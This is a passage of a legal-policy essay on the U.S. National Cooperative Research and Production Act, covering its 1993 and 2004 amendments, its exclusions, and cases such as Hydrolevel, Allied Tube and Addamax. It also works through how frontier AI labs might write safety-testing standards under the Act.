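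The improvement is probably modest. Congress borrowed the standard from *Christiansburg Garment Co. v. EEOC* (1978), in which the Supreme Court decided when an employer who wins a discrimination case can recover fees from the worker who sued. The Court warned judges not to conclude that a claim was baseless just because it failed. Many suits against research ventures would be hard to call baseless, since the rule of reason depends on disputed facts about markets and effects. A company that spends $20 million defeating a reasonable but mistaken claim would recover none of that money, just as under the Clayton Act.

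Congress intended this result. The conference committee dropped the House's loser-pays rule because it did not want to discourage private plaintiffs, who do much of the enforcing of antitrust law. The provision may still deter the weakest suits, because joint ventures have several members, each possibly with its own lawyers, and Wright notes that a plaintiff who has to pay all their fees could owe an extremely large sum.

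A court can also reduce a winner's fee award for bad behavior during the case. For example, if a plaintiff is awarded $15 million in fees but forced the defendants to spend $3 million answering frivolous motions, the judge can subtract the $3 million. The Clayton Act's own fee rule still governs suits that state attorneys general bring on behalf of residents.

### Which protections need a filing

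The table assumes that the venture meets the Act's definition, since conduct outside the definition gets none of these protections.

| Protection | Section | Does the venture need to file? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of reason instead of per se illegality | 4302 | No |
| Fees for a winning defendant if the suit was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith | 4304(a) | No |
| Reduction of a winning plaintiff's fees for its own misconduct in the case | 4304(b) | No |
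| Actual instead of treble damages in private Clayton Act suits | 4303(a) | Yes, and the notification must take effect before the suit |
| Actual instead of treble damages in state suits on behalf of residents | 4303(b) | Yes, on the same condition |
| Cap at actual damages under state antitrust law | 4303(c) | Yes, on the same condition |
| Confidentiality of unpublished material that the agencies hold | 4305(d) | Yes, but it does not depend on publication |

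## 1993: joint production is added, with conditions on location and nationality

The original Act covered two companies while they designed a product together, but not while they manufactured it together. A court would probably have judged a shared factory under the rule of reason anyway, but customers who won a suit over it could have claimed treble damages. In 1993 Congress extended the Act to joint production. Unlike joint research, joint production qualified for the Act's limit on damages only if the venture met conditions on where it made its products and who controlled its members.

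### Why research alone seemed too narrow

Jack Brooks, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Judiciary Committee and sponsored the change, argued that American companies were losing whole industries. He told the House that the United States had lost its lead in steelmaking and shipbuilding in the 1960s, in consumer electronics in the 1970s and in machine tools in the 1980s (Congressional Record, *House of Representatives*, 1993). He thought competitors who shared production could bring out high-technology products faster, which mattered because these products now had short lives on the market. Don Edwards, a congressman from Silicon Valley, was more concerned about money. He said that a company could rarely raise enough capital for a new product by itself, and that foreign competitors had less trouble.

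Clinton (1993), in *Remarks on Signing the National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993*, said that the United States led the world in basic research but also had to be "second to none" in moving technology from the laboratory to the marketplace. The 1984 Act helped only with research.

Hamilton Fish, a New York Republican, had been introducing bills on joint production since 1989. He introduced another in January 1993, then cosponsored the one Brooks introduced on 11 March. According to ProPublica's page *H.R.1313*, the House passed Brooks's bill by voice vote after forty minutes of debate, and the Senate passed it unchanged, also by voice vote. Clinton signed it on 10 June.

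Congress included three findings in the *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* (1993). It found that living standards and success in world markets depend on innovation and its profitable commercialization, that unaffiliated businesses often have to cooperate to innovate, and that companies "may have been" wrong to think antitrust law hindered such cooperation. Congress also renamed the 1984 Act the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which is why many official notices give 1993 as its date.

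### Did production ventures need the help?

The third finding is an odd reason to change a law, because it implies that the law was not the problem. Brooks openly called the antitrust laws "very accommodating" to joint production. He said the problem was a widespread misperception of them among businesses, which his committee had concluded could affect business decisions.

Mike Synar, an Oklahoma Democrat, told the House that the bill was "a remedy in search of a problem". He cited a 1990 Congressional Budget Office report, which found that companies had announced nearly one joint venture a week since the mid-1970s and concluded that antitrust law was not a major constraint. He also cited studies suggesting that research ventures could make the public worse off by reducing competition to innovate. He argued that companies became world-class under pressure from demanding customers and capable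 suppliers, and that a more comfortable home market would not help them.

I think Synar had the stronger argument, although his evidence, the number of ventures that companies announced, does not show how many they abandoned. Brooks's main evidence has a similar weakness. He called the 1984 Act a "pronounced success" because companies had registered more than 300 research ventures under it, but some of them, perhaps most, would have gone ahead without it.

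The limit on damages is also harder to justify as a correction of a misunderstanding, because a clear statement that the rule of reason applies would correct it. Lower damages help only ventures that a court has found unlawful, or that settle because they fear such a finding. The best defense of the limit is the worry that Chief Justice Burger noted in *Texas Industries*, that severe penalties also deter legitimate agreements.

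### The new purposes

Congress replaced the term "joint research and development venture" with "joint venture" and added to the list of purposes that qualify. A venture can now also exist for:

- producing a product, process or service;
- testing in connection with the venture's own production;
- collecting, exchanging and analyzing production information, where the 1984 text mentioned only research information.

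The testing purpose covers only what the venture itself produces. Two carmakers that jointly test airbags they each make separately cannot rely on it. They would have to describe the work as research, such as experiments or the systematic study of observable facts, which the original definition already covered.

The line between research and production also matters because the conditions on location and nationality apply only to production. The 1984 text already allowed the "experimental production" of models and prototypes, so a venture that builds twenty trial engines is doing research. One that builds 20,000 for sale is producing. It is less clear how to classify a product that the members build together and use themselves without selling it, as could happen if AI companies jointly trained a model.

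Competitors that share a factory have more opportunities to collude than those that share a laboratory, since they learn about each other's costs and may be tempted to coordinate output. Congress therefore added several exclusions in 1993, including one for agreements that divide up markets.

### Existing factories

Under one of the new exclusions, section 4301(b)(7), a joint venture does not include the use of existing facilities for production unless the use "involves the production of a new product or technology". This is probably because two rivals who put their old plants under joint control add no capacity and no new product, and may close one plant to raise prices. Clinton's signing remarks fit this explanation, since he said the law's purpose was to create capacity that companies would not otherwise build.

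The word "involves" was a late compromise. The House committee's version excluded any use of existing facilities "in connection with" production unless the use was "for" a new product or technology. A parallel Senate bill, the *National Cooperative Production Amendments Act of 1993* (1993), had the same strict wording. Fish told the House that under this wording, companies that wanted to combine old and new technology might have had to build an entirely new factory to get protection, and the cost could have stopped the project. He explained that "involves" would let them use spare space in an existing factory and make both kinds of product there.

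Neither Fish nor Congress said how much of the output has to be new. On Fish's reading, a factory that makes one new part alongside nine old ones might qualify. A plaintiff could argue that a token new product should not protect a merger of old production lines. Congress also did not say whether a product has to be new to the market or only to the members.

If a venture fails this test, its production falls outside the definition of a joint venture. That production then loses the limit on damages, the guarantee of the rule of reason, and the special rules on legal fees. The arrangement is still not illegal in itself. A court would apply ordinary antitrust law and might well choose the rule of reason.

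### Section 4306

The conditions on location and nationality form a single sentence, which the U.S. Code's *Application of section 4303 protections to production of products, processes, and services* (2020) prints as section 4306. The limit on damages does not apply to a venture's production of a product, process or service unless the venture meets both of these conditions:

1. The principal facilities for that production are in the United States or its territories.
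2. Every party to the venture, and every person who controls a party, is either a United States person or a foreign person from a country that meets an equal-treatment test. The country's law must give United States persons antitrust treatment "no less favorable" than its own nationals receive when they take part in production ventures.

The conditions in section 4306 apply only to the limit on damages in section 4303. A production venture that fails either condition is still covered by the rule of reason under section 4302 and the fee rules under section 4304. Research ventures do not have to meet the conditions, so a laboratory in Switzerland with members from ten countries can still limit its damages by filing. A venture that does both kinds of work and fails either condition loses the limit only for its production.

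Read literally, the conditions do not apply to testing or to exchanges of production information either. Section 4306 refers only to the purpose of producing something, and Congress listed the other two separately. A plaintiff would probably argue that checking goods as they leave the production line is part of producing them.

Congress did not define "principal". Fish told the House that the word leaves room for "significant production facilities" abroad, as long as they complement what the venture does in the United States. The term is easy to apply to a venture with a large American factory and a small foreign supplier of parts. If a venture has most of its workers in one country and most of its machinery in another, a court would have to decide whether to go by workers or machinery.

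Congress did not define control either. Fish said that the committee had found no common definition in four sets of federal rules, on utility holding companies, investment companies, bank deposit insurance and securities. It settled on the power to direct a company's management or policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or seats on the board. Fish spoke of "having and exercising" this power, but the agencies' account in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Implements New Notice Provisions of the National Cooperative Production Amendments* (1993) mentions only having it. The difference could matter for a foreign investor that owns most of a company's shares but does not direct its managers.

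### Disclosing nationality

If production is one of a venture's purposes, section 4305(a)(1)(C) requires its notification to give the identity and nationality of every party, and of every person who controls a party alone or as part of a group, even if all the parties are American. For a corporation, the DOJ asks for its name, its place of incorporation and the location of its main executive offices. The DOJ also asks ventures to state clearly that production is one of their purposes.

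The public notice does not have to include these details, so a customer who is thinking of suing may not learn from it that a foreign company controls one of the members.

### A plant in Ohio, and the same plant abroad

Suppose an American company and the American subsidiary of a Japanese company agree to build a plant in Ohio to make a new type of truck brake. They notify the agencies on time, declare production as a purpose and disclose the Japanese parent. Each company sells its share of the brakes separately. Some years later, truck makers sue. The court applies the rule of reason and finds that only these two companies could make the brake, that they would otherwise have competed, and that the truck makers lost $30 million as a result.

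The plant is in the United States, so the venture meets the first condition. The American company meets the second if no foreign person controls it. Fish said that a foreign company's subsidiary is a United States person if it is incorporated in the United States and has its principal facilities and operations there. But the Japanese parent controls the subsidiary, so the parent must qualify too. It does, because under a 1953 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation, Japan and the United States promise each other's companies equal treatment. The members therefore owe $30 million plus interest.

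If the members had built the same plant in Mexico, they would owe $90 million. Mexico's free trade agreement with the United States would not change this, because a treaty can help meet only the nationality condition. The plant's location would change the amount of damages, but the court would still use the rule of reason to decide whether the members broke the law.

| Change to the example | Does the Act guarantee the rule of reason? | What the members owe, before legal fees |
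|---|---|---|
| None: new plant in Ohio, Japanese parent | Yes | $30 million plus interest |
| The plant is in Mexico | Yes | $90 million |
| The plant is in Ohio, and a small workshop in Mexico supplies castings | Yes | Probably $30 million plus interest |
| The parent comes from a country that fails the equal-treatment test | Yes | $90 million |
| The members make an old brake in an existing Ohio plant and add nothing new | No, but a court may still apply it | $90 million |
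| The plant is in Mexico, but the whole loss came from joint research that the members had notified | Yes | $30 million plus interest |

In the fourth row, the American company loses the limit because of its partner's parent. Section 4306 applies to the venture's production as a whole, so if one member does not qualify, they all lose it. An American company therefore has reason to check who owns its partner before signing, and to ask for a right to leave if the owner changes. Section 4306 does not specify when a venture has to meet the conditions. If a company from a country that fails the test bought the partner in the fifth year, the members would probably lose the limit for production after that date, but a plaintiff might claim treble damages for the earlier years too.

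Brooks told the House that the location condition should promote job growth "with no costs to the Government or the consumer", but injured customers give up two-thirds of what they could otherwise win. The condition also gives companies little reason to build in the United States, because meeting it saves money only if the venture later faces an antitrust claim, while wages, taxes and transport costs matter every year.

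### Who decides whether a country treats Americans equally

The equal-treatment test compares how a country treats American companies with how it treats its own, not its laws with American law. A country that banned all production ventures would therefore pass if the ban applied to everyone.

For most of the United States' main trading partners, the comparison is probably unnecessary. The House committee wrote in its report that a country's "law" includes its international agreements, and that a country satisfies the test if it has promised American companies national treatment, meaning the same treatment it gives its own companies. The committee listed treaties of friendship, commerce and navigation, bilateral investment treaties, free trade agreements and certain instruments of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The DOJ quoted this passage in its 1993 statement, and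 the FTC concurred. Clinton also promised to apply the Act consistently with these commitments.

Fish also said the committee did not want federal courts or agencies to investigate whether a country was keeping its treaty promise, because the treaties have their own procedures for disputes. This makes the test easy to apply, but a Japanese company would pass even if an American competitor could show that Japanese officials favored local firms.

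As with the rest of the Act, only a court can decide whether a venture meets the conditions, and the judge does not have to follow the committee report or the DOJ's statement. A plaintiff could argue that by "law" Congress meant a country's actual antitrust rules. The venture's members would probably win, because American courts try not to read a statute to conflict with a treaty. Their position would be weaker if the controlling company came from a country such as China, which has no investment treaty or free trade agreement with the United States and does not belong to the OECD. They would then have to prove how Chinese antitrust law treats American companies in production ventures.

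No court appears to have ruled on section 4306, which is unsurprising because the issue arises only if a production venture has notified the agencies, faces a claim for damages and has a foreign plant or a foreign owner. It is also hard to tell how many ventures have declared production as a purpose. Brooks's 1993 figure of more than 300 covers only research ventures, and later public notices describe each venture's work only in general terms.

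## 2004: protection for standards bodies but not for their members

The 1993 version of the Act covered companies that did research or made products together, but it did not mention the organizations that write technical standards. Competitors meet in these organizations to agree, for example, on how a boiler must shut itself off or which kinds of pipe may hold electrical wiring. In 2004 Congress gave the organizations much the same protection as joint ventures, but gave almost none to the companies that take part in them.

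### The boiler case

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) gave standards bodies a reason to worry. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a non-profit, and 46 states had adopted its safety code for boilers. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 a rival, Hydrolevel, won over an important customer with a cutoff that waited briefly before acting, so that bubbling water would not trigger it by mistake.

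John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and the chairman, an insurance executive named T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. As was routine, an ASME employee passed the letter to Hardin, who replied that with a delay there would be "no positive assurance" of a safe water level. Because he classed the reply as unofficial, he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee, and it went out on ASME's stationery with the employee's signature. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code. ASME later wrote to Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays, but customers remained wary, and Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for salvage value.

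Hydrolevel sued after James described his part in the letter to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. James's and Hardin's companies settled, leaving ASME as the only defendant at trial. The jury awarded $3.3 million before trebling, according to the House Judiciary Committee's report *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2003* (2003). An appeals court later found the amount excessive.

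The Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three, although ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor meant to gain from it. Justice Blackmun reasoned that Hardin had "apparent authority" because outsiders had good reason to think he spoke for ASME, and that the letter did harm because they trusted ASME. He added that requiring plaintiffs to prove that ASME approved of the misconduct would encourage it to know as little as possible about what its volunteers did. Justice Powell's dissent warned of a "potentially crippling burden of treble damages" on non-profits.

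### Why Congress acted 22 years later

In 1995 Congress told federal agencies to use privately written standards wherever practicable, and these replaced thousands of government specifications. Private bodies had in effect taken over a government job, but without the government's general protection from antitrust suits.

At the House Judiciary Committee's April 2003 hearing on the bill, James Shannon, president of the National Fire Protection Association, said that companies had named his organization in several antitrust suits. A Justice Department official had told him that none of the organizations that had sought antitrust relief before his had actually been sued. The committee's report described another suit, against the standards body ASTM. At the Environmental Protection Agency's request, ASTM had written a standard that raised the number of approved ways to inspect old underground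 storage tanks from one to four. Opponents who had spent six years in the process then sued, and the parties settled in 2002 on sealed terms.

This is better evidence of a problem than Congress had in 1984 or 1993, when supporters relied mostly on companies' fears. But it documents the cost of defending lawsuits, while the 2004 law mainly reduces what defendants owe when they lose. Shannon's association had never lost a suit, and Congress described the chance of liability as "remote in most cases" in the *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004*. As with joint ventures, though, lower damages make a weak suit cheaper to settle.

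### What the organizations received

President Bush signed the law on 22 June 2004. The Justice Department (2004) explained that week that a qualifying organization gets the rule of reason, the special rule on legal fees and the limit on damages, and that again only the limit on damages requires a notification. The organization has 90 days to file from the start of the standards work, not from the date of an agreement, and does not have to list the companies taking part.

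The protected work includes writing, revising and interpreting a standard, using it to check whether products comply, and setting policies on patents and other intellectual property. The conduct in *Hydrolevel* counts as interpreting a standard. If the law had existed then and ASME had filed in time, it would have owed $3.3 million plus interest on the jury's figure, instead of $9.9 million. ASME would still have been liable, because Congress did not change the rule on apparent authority.

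Section 4301(c) excludes three kinds of conduct:

- exchanging information among competitors about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution, unless the standards work reasonably requires it;
- agreements or other conduct that would divide a market with a competitor;
- agreements that would set or restrain prices.

Shannon told the committee that boycotts would also fall outside the protection, but Congress did not list them among the exclusions. Congress also did not exclude agreements that restrict production or marketing, although it had done so for joint ventures. That exclusion would hardly have worked for standards, because a standard for safe boilers is meant to keep unsafe boilers off the market. The Supreme Court has called agreement on a product standard "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute or purchase certain types of products".

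### Which organizations qualify

A standards development organization is a domestic or international body that plans, develops, establishes or coordinates voluntary consensus standards, and whose procedures have five attributes. Congress took these from a 1998 circular in which the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies how to use private standards. In its findings, it explained the principles roughly as follows:

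- **Openness.** The body notifies everyone it knows the work will affect, and lets them take part.
- **Balance of interests.** No single group dominates the work.
- **Due process.** People can state a position and have it considered, with ready access to essential information about the standard.
- **Appeals.** Anyone who loses can challenge the decision.
- **Consensus.** The body reaches substantial agreement on all material points after considering every objection. It does not need unanimity.

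The law does not require the organization to be a non-profit, although the committee assumed in its report that it would be. The law also does not require accreditation by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which approves the procedures of American standards bodies. Accreditation would be useful evidence in court, because ANSI requires a balanced voting group, public circulation of drafts, an attempt to resolve negative comments, and an appeals process.

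It is less clear whether the Act protects an organization that has good rules but ignores them. Congress defined the organization as one "using" such procedures, so a plaintiff could argue that a body which let one chairman answer alone had not used them. The organization could reply that Congress was describing how it normally works, and that it still meets the definition after one lapse.

### Why members are mostly left out

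Congress excluded participating companies in three places. Section 4301(a)(8) states that a standards development organization does not include the parties taking part in it, so the new guarantee of the rule of reason belongs to the organization alone. Section 4303(e) preserves treble damages, and section 4304(c) removes the special fee rule, for a participant who meets all of these conditions:

1. It took part directly in standards work in which a court finds an antitrust violation. For damages, taking part through an employee or agent is enough.
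2. It is not a full-time employee of the organization.
3. It is in a line of business likely to benefit directly from the work, or is the employee or agent of someone who is.

A company needs the limit on damages only if the court finds a violation, so the first condition does not protect a competitor that sits on the committee.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) shows why Congress had reason to exclude members of standards bodies from the protection. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 the code allowed steel pipes for electrical wiring but not plastic ones. Indian Head, which made plastic pipes, proposed a change, and an expert panel at the association approved it. According to Justia's text of the ruling, the proposal then needed only a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting.

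Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel pipes for wiring, agreed with other steel interests to fill the meeting with new members. A lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that Allied alone had signed up 155 people, including sales agents and a sales director's wife, and that the steel side had a total of 230 votes. The proposal failed, and the association's board rejected an appeal. Indian Head sued Allied. According to Judge Lumbard of the appeals court, the jury awarded $3.8 million before trebling. The trial judge set the verdict aside because companies are generally immune from antitrust liability when they jointly lobby the government. The Supreme Court held that this immunity did not protect Allied, even though governments routinely turned the code into law.

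If the same thing happened today, the association could probably claim the Act's protection. Allied could not, because its own people voted and it sold the competing product, so it would still owe $11.4 million. The steel companies used the association's open membership against it even though it had an expert panel, a vote and an appeal. In *Allied Tube* the Court accepted that private standards can help competition, but only with procedures that keep self-interested members from biasing the result.

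*New Antitrust Protection for Standards Development Organizations* (2004), by the law firm Venable, reported the complaint that the law did not go far enough because it left out members. The complaint has some merit, since standards bodies depend on companies to lend them engineers, and those companies still face treble damages. But Congress found that the organizations do not stand to gain from antitrust violations. Their members often do, and in both court cases a member started the trouble.

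In section 108 of the 2004 law, Congress left the antitrust treatment of participants in standards bodies unchanged, including the test that courts apply to them. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, but only as a matter of judicial practice.

Members may also have gained one small benefit, the ability to recover legal fees after defeating a baseless suit. The fee rule covers any party that defeats a claim based on the organization's standards work, and the exception in section 4304(c) applies only where a court finds a violation. A plaintiff could argue that section 108 bars such recovery.

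### Two ways to write AI safety standards

Suppose several frontier labs want a common method for testing whether an AI model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. They could write it in a forum that admits only frontier labs, or in an open body that also includes business customers, smaller developers, academics and independent testers.

| Attribute | Closed forum of labs | Open body |
|---|---|---|
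| Openness | Fails: smaller developers and outside testers cannot take part | Met if it announces the work and admits anyone affected, at a fee they can afford |
| Balance of interests | Almost certainly fails: the members are all frontier labs | Met if it limits the labs' share of votes |
| Due process | Members can object, but outsiders cannot | Met if it publishes drafts and answers comments |
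| Appeals | Available at most to members | Met if outsiders can appeal too |
| Consensus | Easy to reach, but only among the labs | Harder to reach, but meets the definition |

The labs could argue that their interests differ, since some give their models away and others charge for access, but a court would probably still treat them as one group of producers. A forum with the same members as the Frontier Model Forum would therefore have to give votes to outsiders to qualify as a standards developer. When the law passed, ACHR News reported in *New Law Provides Anti-Trust Relief to Standards Developers* (2004) that ARI, an air-conditioning industry association, counted itself as a standards developer. But whether a trade association qualifies depends on who can take part and vote, not on what it calls itself.

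The closed forum and its members would gain nothing from the 2004 amendments, but that would not make their work illegal. They could also try to file notice of it as a joint research venture, as some industry consortia have done, and the limit on damages would then cover the labs themselves.

The open body would receive all three protections if it filed, but its member labs would gain very little directly. Suppose a lab's employee, as chair of a committee, issues an interpretation wrongly stating that a start-up's cheaper testing tool does not meet the standard. The start-up loses $20 million in sales and wins a suit against both the body and the lab. If the body has filed, it owes $20 million plus interest, but the lab owes $60 million.

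A lab that considered only its own legal exposure might therefore prefer a closed research venture to an open standards body, although the open body has better safeguards against collusion. But a closed venture is less useful for agreements about members' own products, because Congress excluded most such agreements from the definition of a joint venture. An open body can go further by writing a standard that unsafe models would fail. If the labs then sign a separate contract not to release models that fail, the body's protection does not cover that contract, because it is the labs' own conduct.

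Open procedures still help the labs indirectly. A lab that sends an engineer to a balanced committee with public drafts and a working appeals process has a better defense under the rule of reason than a lab that agreed on the same test in private. The labs also would not have to create a new body, since ANSI had accredited nearly 300 standards developers by 2003.

Speed is the main practical difficulty. Congress noted that organizations reaffirm, revise or reissue most standards every three to five years, and the dispute over ASTM's tank standard lasted longer than that. Methods for testing AI models become outdated much faster. An AI standards body would need frequent amendments and quick answers about whether a new test or safeguard complies, and it would probably depend on volunteers from the labs to write them. James and Hardin misused ASME's name doing this kind of work, so the body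 would need to bar people from answering questions that affect their employers' competitors and have a second person check each reply.

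## What the Act leaves exposed, and what courts have made of it

A venture can sign a contract, file on time and list every member, yet part of what it does may still have no protection, because section 4301 defines "joint venture" broadly but excludes eight activities. Congress wrote three of these exclusions in 1984 and added five in 1993, when it extended the Act to production, according to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 4301*.

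### The eight exclusions

1. Exchanging price and cost data (1984). This covers information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing and distribution, unless the venture's purpose reasonably requires the exchange. Two battery makers developing a cheaper electrode have to know what each spends on the old one, or they can't tell whether the project has worked. They don't need to know what discounts the other gives to carmakers.
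2. Restricting marketing (1984, rewritten in 1993). This covers any agreement "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving" the way a member markets, distributes or provides any product, including the one the venture makes. Members can still divide the venture's output among themselves and license the patents and trade secrets that come out of it. Two tire makers with a joint plant can therefore each take half the tires and sell them separately. If they agree to sell through one office with one price list, the selling is outside the Act.
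3. Restricting outside research or inventions (1984). Members fall under this exclusion if they limit each other's research elsewhere, or control what each does with inventions that did not come from the venture. The exception is for restrictions that protect secrets. Three drug makers studying an enzyme together can keep scientists who have seen a partner's unpublished compounds off a competing project. If they agree that none of them will study the disease alone, because doing the work twice wastes money, that promise has no protection.
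4. Dividing markets (1993). Two paint makers develop a new coating and agree that one will sell it in the eastern states and the other in the western states. It makes no difference that neither would have paid for the research without a territory of its own.
5. Exchanging outside production data (1993). Two steelmakers with a joint mill can share everything about how that mill runs. They can share furnace data from their own mills only if the joint project reasonably requires it, and monthly output figures would rarely pass.
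6. Restricting outside production (1993, although the 1984 exclusion on marketing already covered production). Two chipmakers open a joint factory, and each promises to close one of its old lines. The factory can qualify, but the promise cannot.
7. Using existing factories (1993), unless the use involves a new product or technology. Two glassmakers that move their ordinary bottle production into one of their old plants get no protection for it.
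8. Other restrictions on members (1993). This catch-all covers any rule about what members do, alone or together, that the venture's purpose does not reasonably require. Machine-tool makers working on a laser cutter can oblige each other to lend engineers. A rule that no member may join a particular trade association would probably be outside the Act.

The exclusions on price data, production data and other restrictions all make an exception for what is "reasonably required to carry out the purpose of such venture". Congress did not define the phrase. It sounds looser than "necessary", but members must judge what it allows when they sign, and a court may review that judgment years later. The exception for limits on outside research is narrower, because the only acceptable reason is to prevent misuse of confidential information or of the venture's results. Companies often have other honest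 reasons to limit each other's outside research. For example, each may worry that its partner will send second-rate staff to the joint project and keep its best people for a project of its own.

The exclusions on marketing, market division and outside production have no exception of this kind, so the members' reasons don't matter. Members also can't rely on the catch-all's exception for marketing, outside research or outside production, because the catch-all applies "except as provided in" those three exclusions.

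Read literally, the Act's exclusions cover some promises that look harmless. Suppose several carmakers jointly design a safer seat-belt buckle and then agree that each will fit it in every car from a certain year. The Act protects the design work. The promise to use the buckle appears to fall under the exclusions on marketing and outside production, because it requires members to produce and sell something in a particular form. The carmakers could keep the whole project within the Act by designing the buckle together and each deciding separately whether to adopt it.

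The exclusion on market division is also hard to reconcile with the permission to license the venture's results. Research partners commonly give each member the exclusive right to use a discovery in its own field, such as a new polymer in medical devices for one and in packaging for the other. Congress exempted the licensing of jointly developed patents from the marketing exclusion, but did not repeat the exemption for market division. A member accused of dividing the market could reply that Congress would hardly have allowed licenses in one paragraph and excluded them in another. That seems the better reading for partners in unrelated businesses, who are not competitors anyway, but it is less safe for two packaging companies that use licenses to divide customers.

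### What happens to excluded conduct

When the Act excludes an activity, the rest of the venture keeps its protection. Suppose two pump makers file notice of a joint venture to design a quieter pump, and their sales managers use the project meetings to agree on prices for the old models. Customers who overpaid for the old pumps can claim treble damages, and the DOJ can prosecute the price fixing as a crime. A competitor that sues over the joint design work still has to win under the rule of reason and can recover only its actual loss.

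A plaintiff has an incentive to describe the research as a cover for the price agreement. If the research was a complete sham, the plaintiff should succeed, since the companies did not act for a research purpose. In less extreme cases, the members will have to separate the two activities using whatever records they kept, so it helps them to have an agenda and minutes for each meeting.

An activity without the Act's protection can still be legal, because courts judge it under ordinary antitrust law, which is often lenient toward restrictions that help a genuine venture work. Under the ancillary restraints doctrine, a restriction escapes the per se rule if it is subordinate to a legitimate collaboration and reasonably necessary to it. *The Ancillary Restraints Doctrine After Dagher* quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that the doctrine concerns limits a venture places on "nonventure activities".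 The drug makers' promise not to study the disease separately is a restriction of this kind. The Act would not protect it, but they could defend it by showing that the joint project would have failed without it.

In *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), the case in that title, Texaco and Shell had combined their refining and sale of gasoline in the western United States, and the joint company charged one price for both brands. The Supreme Court held that this was not per se illegal, because a lawful venture has to set a price for what it sells. The ruling gave the companies the same test as section 4302, which would not have covered their pricing because selling to the public is not among the purposes Congress listed in the Act.

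### What a notified venture can still face

A venture that avoids all eight exclusions and files correctly can still lose under the rule of reason and owe actual damages. The plaintiff can also seek an injunction, since section 4303 limits only monetary awards. A judge could order the members to stop exchanging data, license their results to competitors or dissolve the venture. If they have spent several hundred million dollars on a laboratory, such an order could cost them more than the damages.

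The DOJ and the FTC can also sue, and they do not have to show that anyone lost money. Filing may attract their attention, since DOJ staff check each notification for problems. Under the DOJ's manual, staff also read each update together with the earlier filings to see whether a change in members or purposes raises a new concern. A consortium that reports new members every few months is therefore reviewed again each time.

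Merger law also applies. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions of stock or assets that may substantially lessen competition, and creating a jointly owned company can count as an acquisition. Wright discusses section 7 among the rules that governed research ventures before 1984. Section 4302 adds little here, because courts already judge mergers by their likely effects. A notification under the Act does not replace the notice that companies must file before large mergers.

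Other countries apply their own competition law to ventures that affect their markets, and an American notification has no effect there. A 2023 European Union regulation exempts joint research agreements that meet its conditions. For competitors, these include a combined market share of no more than 25 percent when they sign. An American venture between competitors who together have 60 percent of a European market would have to defend its agreement there without this exemption, even if it had met every requirement of the Act.

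### When the federal government is the customer

A plaintiff that buys from a notified venture can normally recover only its actual loss, but the federal government seems to be an exception. Section 4A of the Clayton Act lets the United States sue for three times its loss when an antitrust violation injures its business or property, for example by raising the price it pays for equipment. Section 4303 limits what private plaintiffs and states can recover under sections 4 and 4C of the Clayton Act, but does not mention section 4A.

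This gap made no difference in 1984, because section 4A then let the government recover only its actual damages. Congress raised the award to treble damages in 1990. It has amended the Act twice since then without adding section 4A to the list.

A venture's lawyers could still argue that the limit applies to the government's claims, because the 1993 purpose clause makes no exception for them. Nor does the DOJ's manual when it describes notified ventures as liable for actual damages. But section 4303(a) limits what a "person" recovers on a claim under section 4, and the Supreme Court held in 1941 that the United States was not a "person" entitled to sue for treble damages. Congress created section 4A for that reason. Section 4303(a) does not mention section 4A, and a general statement of purpose is a weak basis for adding it.

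Suppose a notified venture of radar makers, with its plant in the United States, unlawfully overcharges an airline, a state police force and the Air Force by $10 million each. The airline would recover $10 million plus interest. So would the state, because a state that sues as a customer counts as a "person" under section 4. The Air Force's claim would be worth $30 million. Notification therefore protects companies that sell heavily to the federal government less than their lawyers' usual summary of the Act suggests.

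### Addamax and the Unix consortium

Courts have said very little about any of this. Veronica Dougherty's *Antitrust Advantages to Joint Ventures under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act* (1999) observed that the scope of a legal doctrine remains somewhat uncertain until judges have worked on it. Fifteen years after Congress passed the Act, the leading case, over a consortium of computer makers, had just ended without a ruling on any of the Act's provisions.

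AT&T had invented Unix, a popular operating system for larger computers. In the late 1980s it began to restrict its Unix licenses and work closely with Sun Microsystems, a computer manufacturer. In May 1988 a group of Sun's competitors formed the Open Software Foundation, a non-profit, to develop an alternative version of Unix. Its sponsors included Hewlett-Packard, Digital and IBM, and it registered under the 1984 Act. In November 1989 it asked two small companies, Addamax and SecureWare, to bid to supply the security software, and in late December it chose SecureWare. Addamax sued in 1991. It claimed that the sponsors were running a buyers' cartel to push down the price of software, and that they had picked SecureWare months before the bids came in.

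In *Addamax Corp. v. Open Software Foundation, Inc.* (Tauro, 1995), the trial judge dismissed the per se claims. He relied on ordinary case law, under which courts accept that joint buying can save money, and on the difficulty of predicting how common standards would affect the computer industry. He mentioned the Act only in a footnote, as a law offering "some antitrust protection" to ventures formed for certain purposes.

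Judge Tauro let the rule-of-reason claims go to trial, partly because of the sponsors' own documents. According to one internal memo, they wanted "a hammer, axe or two-by-four" to use against the competition, and Hewlett-Packard staff held a "Beat Sun" conference. There was also evidence that the consortium did little research of its own and mostly assembled the system from components it bought. Notification under the Act does not keep such documents out of court.

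Two other claims survived. One, under the merger provision of the Clayton Act, survived because the sponsors might have acquired an asset in return for their contributions. The other, under Massachusetts law, was that the defendants had interfered with Addamax's contracts. The Act probably would not limit damages on such a claim, because section 4303(c) covers only state laws on conduct "similar to that forbidden by the antitrust laws", and interfering with a contract can be unlawful without any harm to competition.

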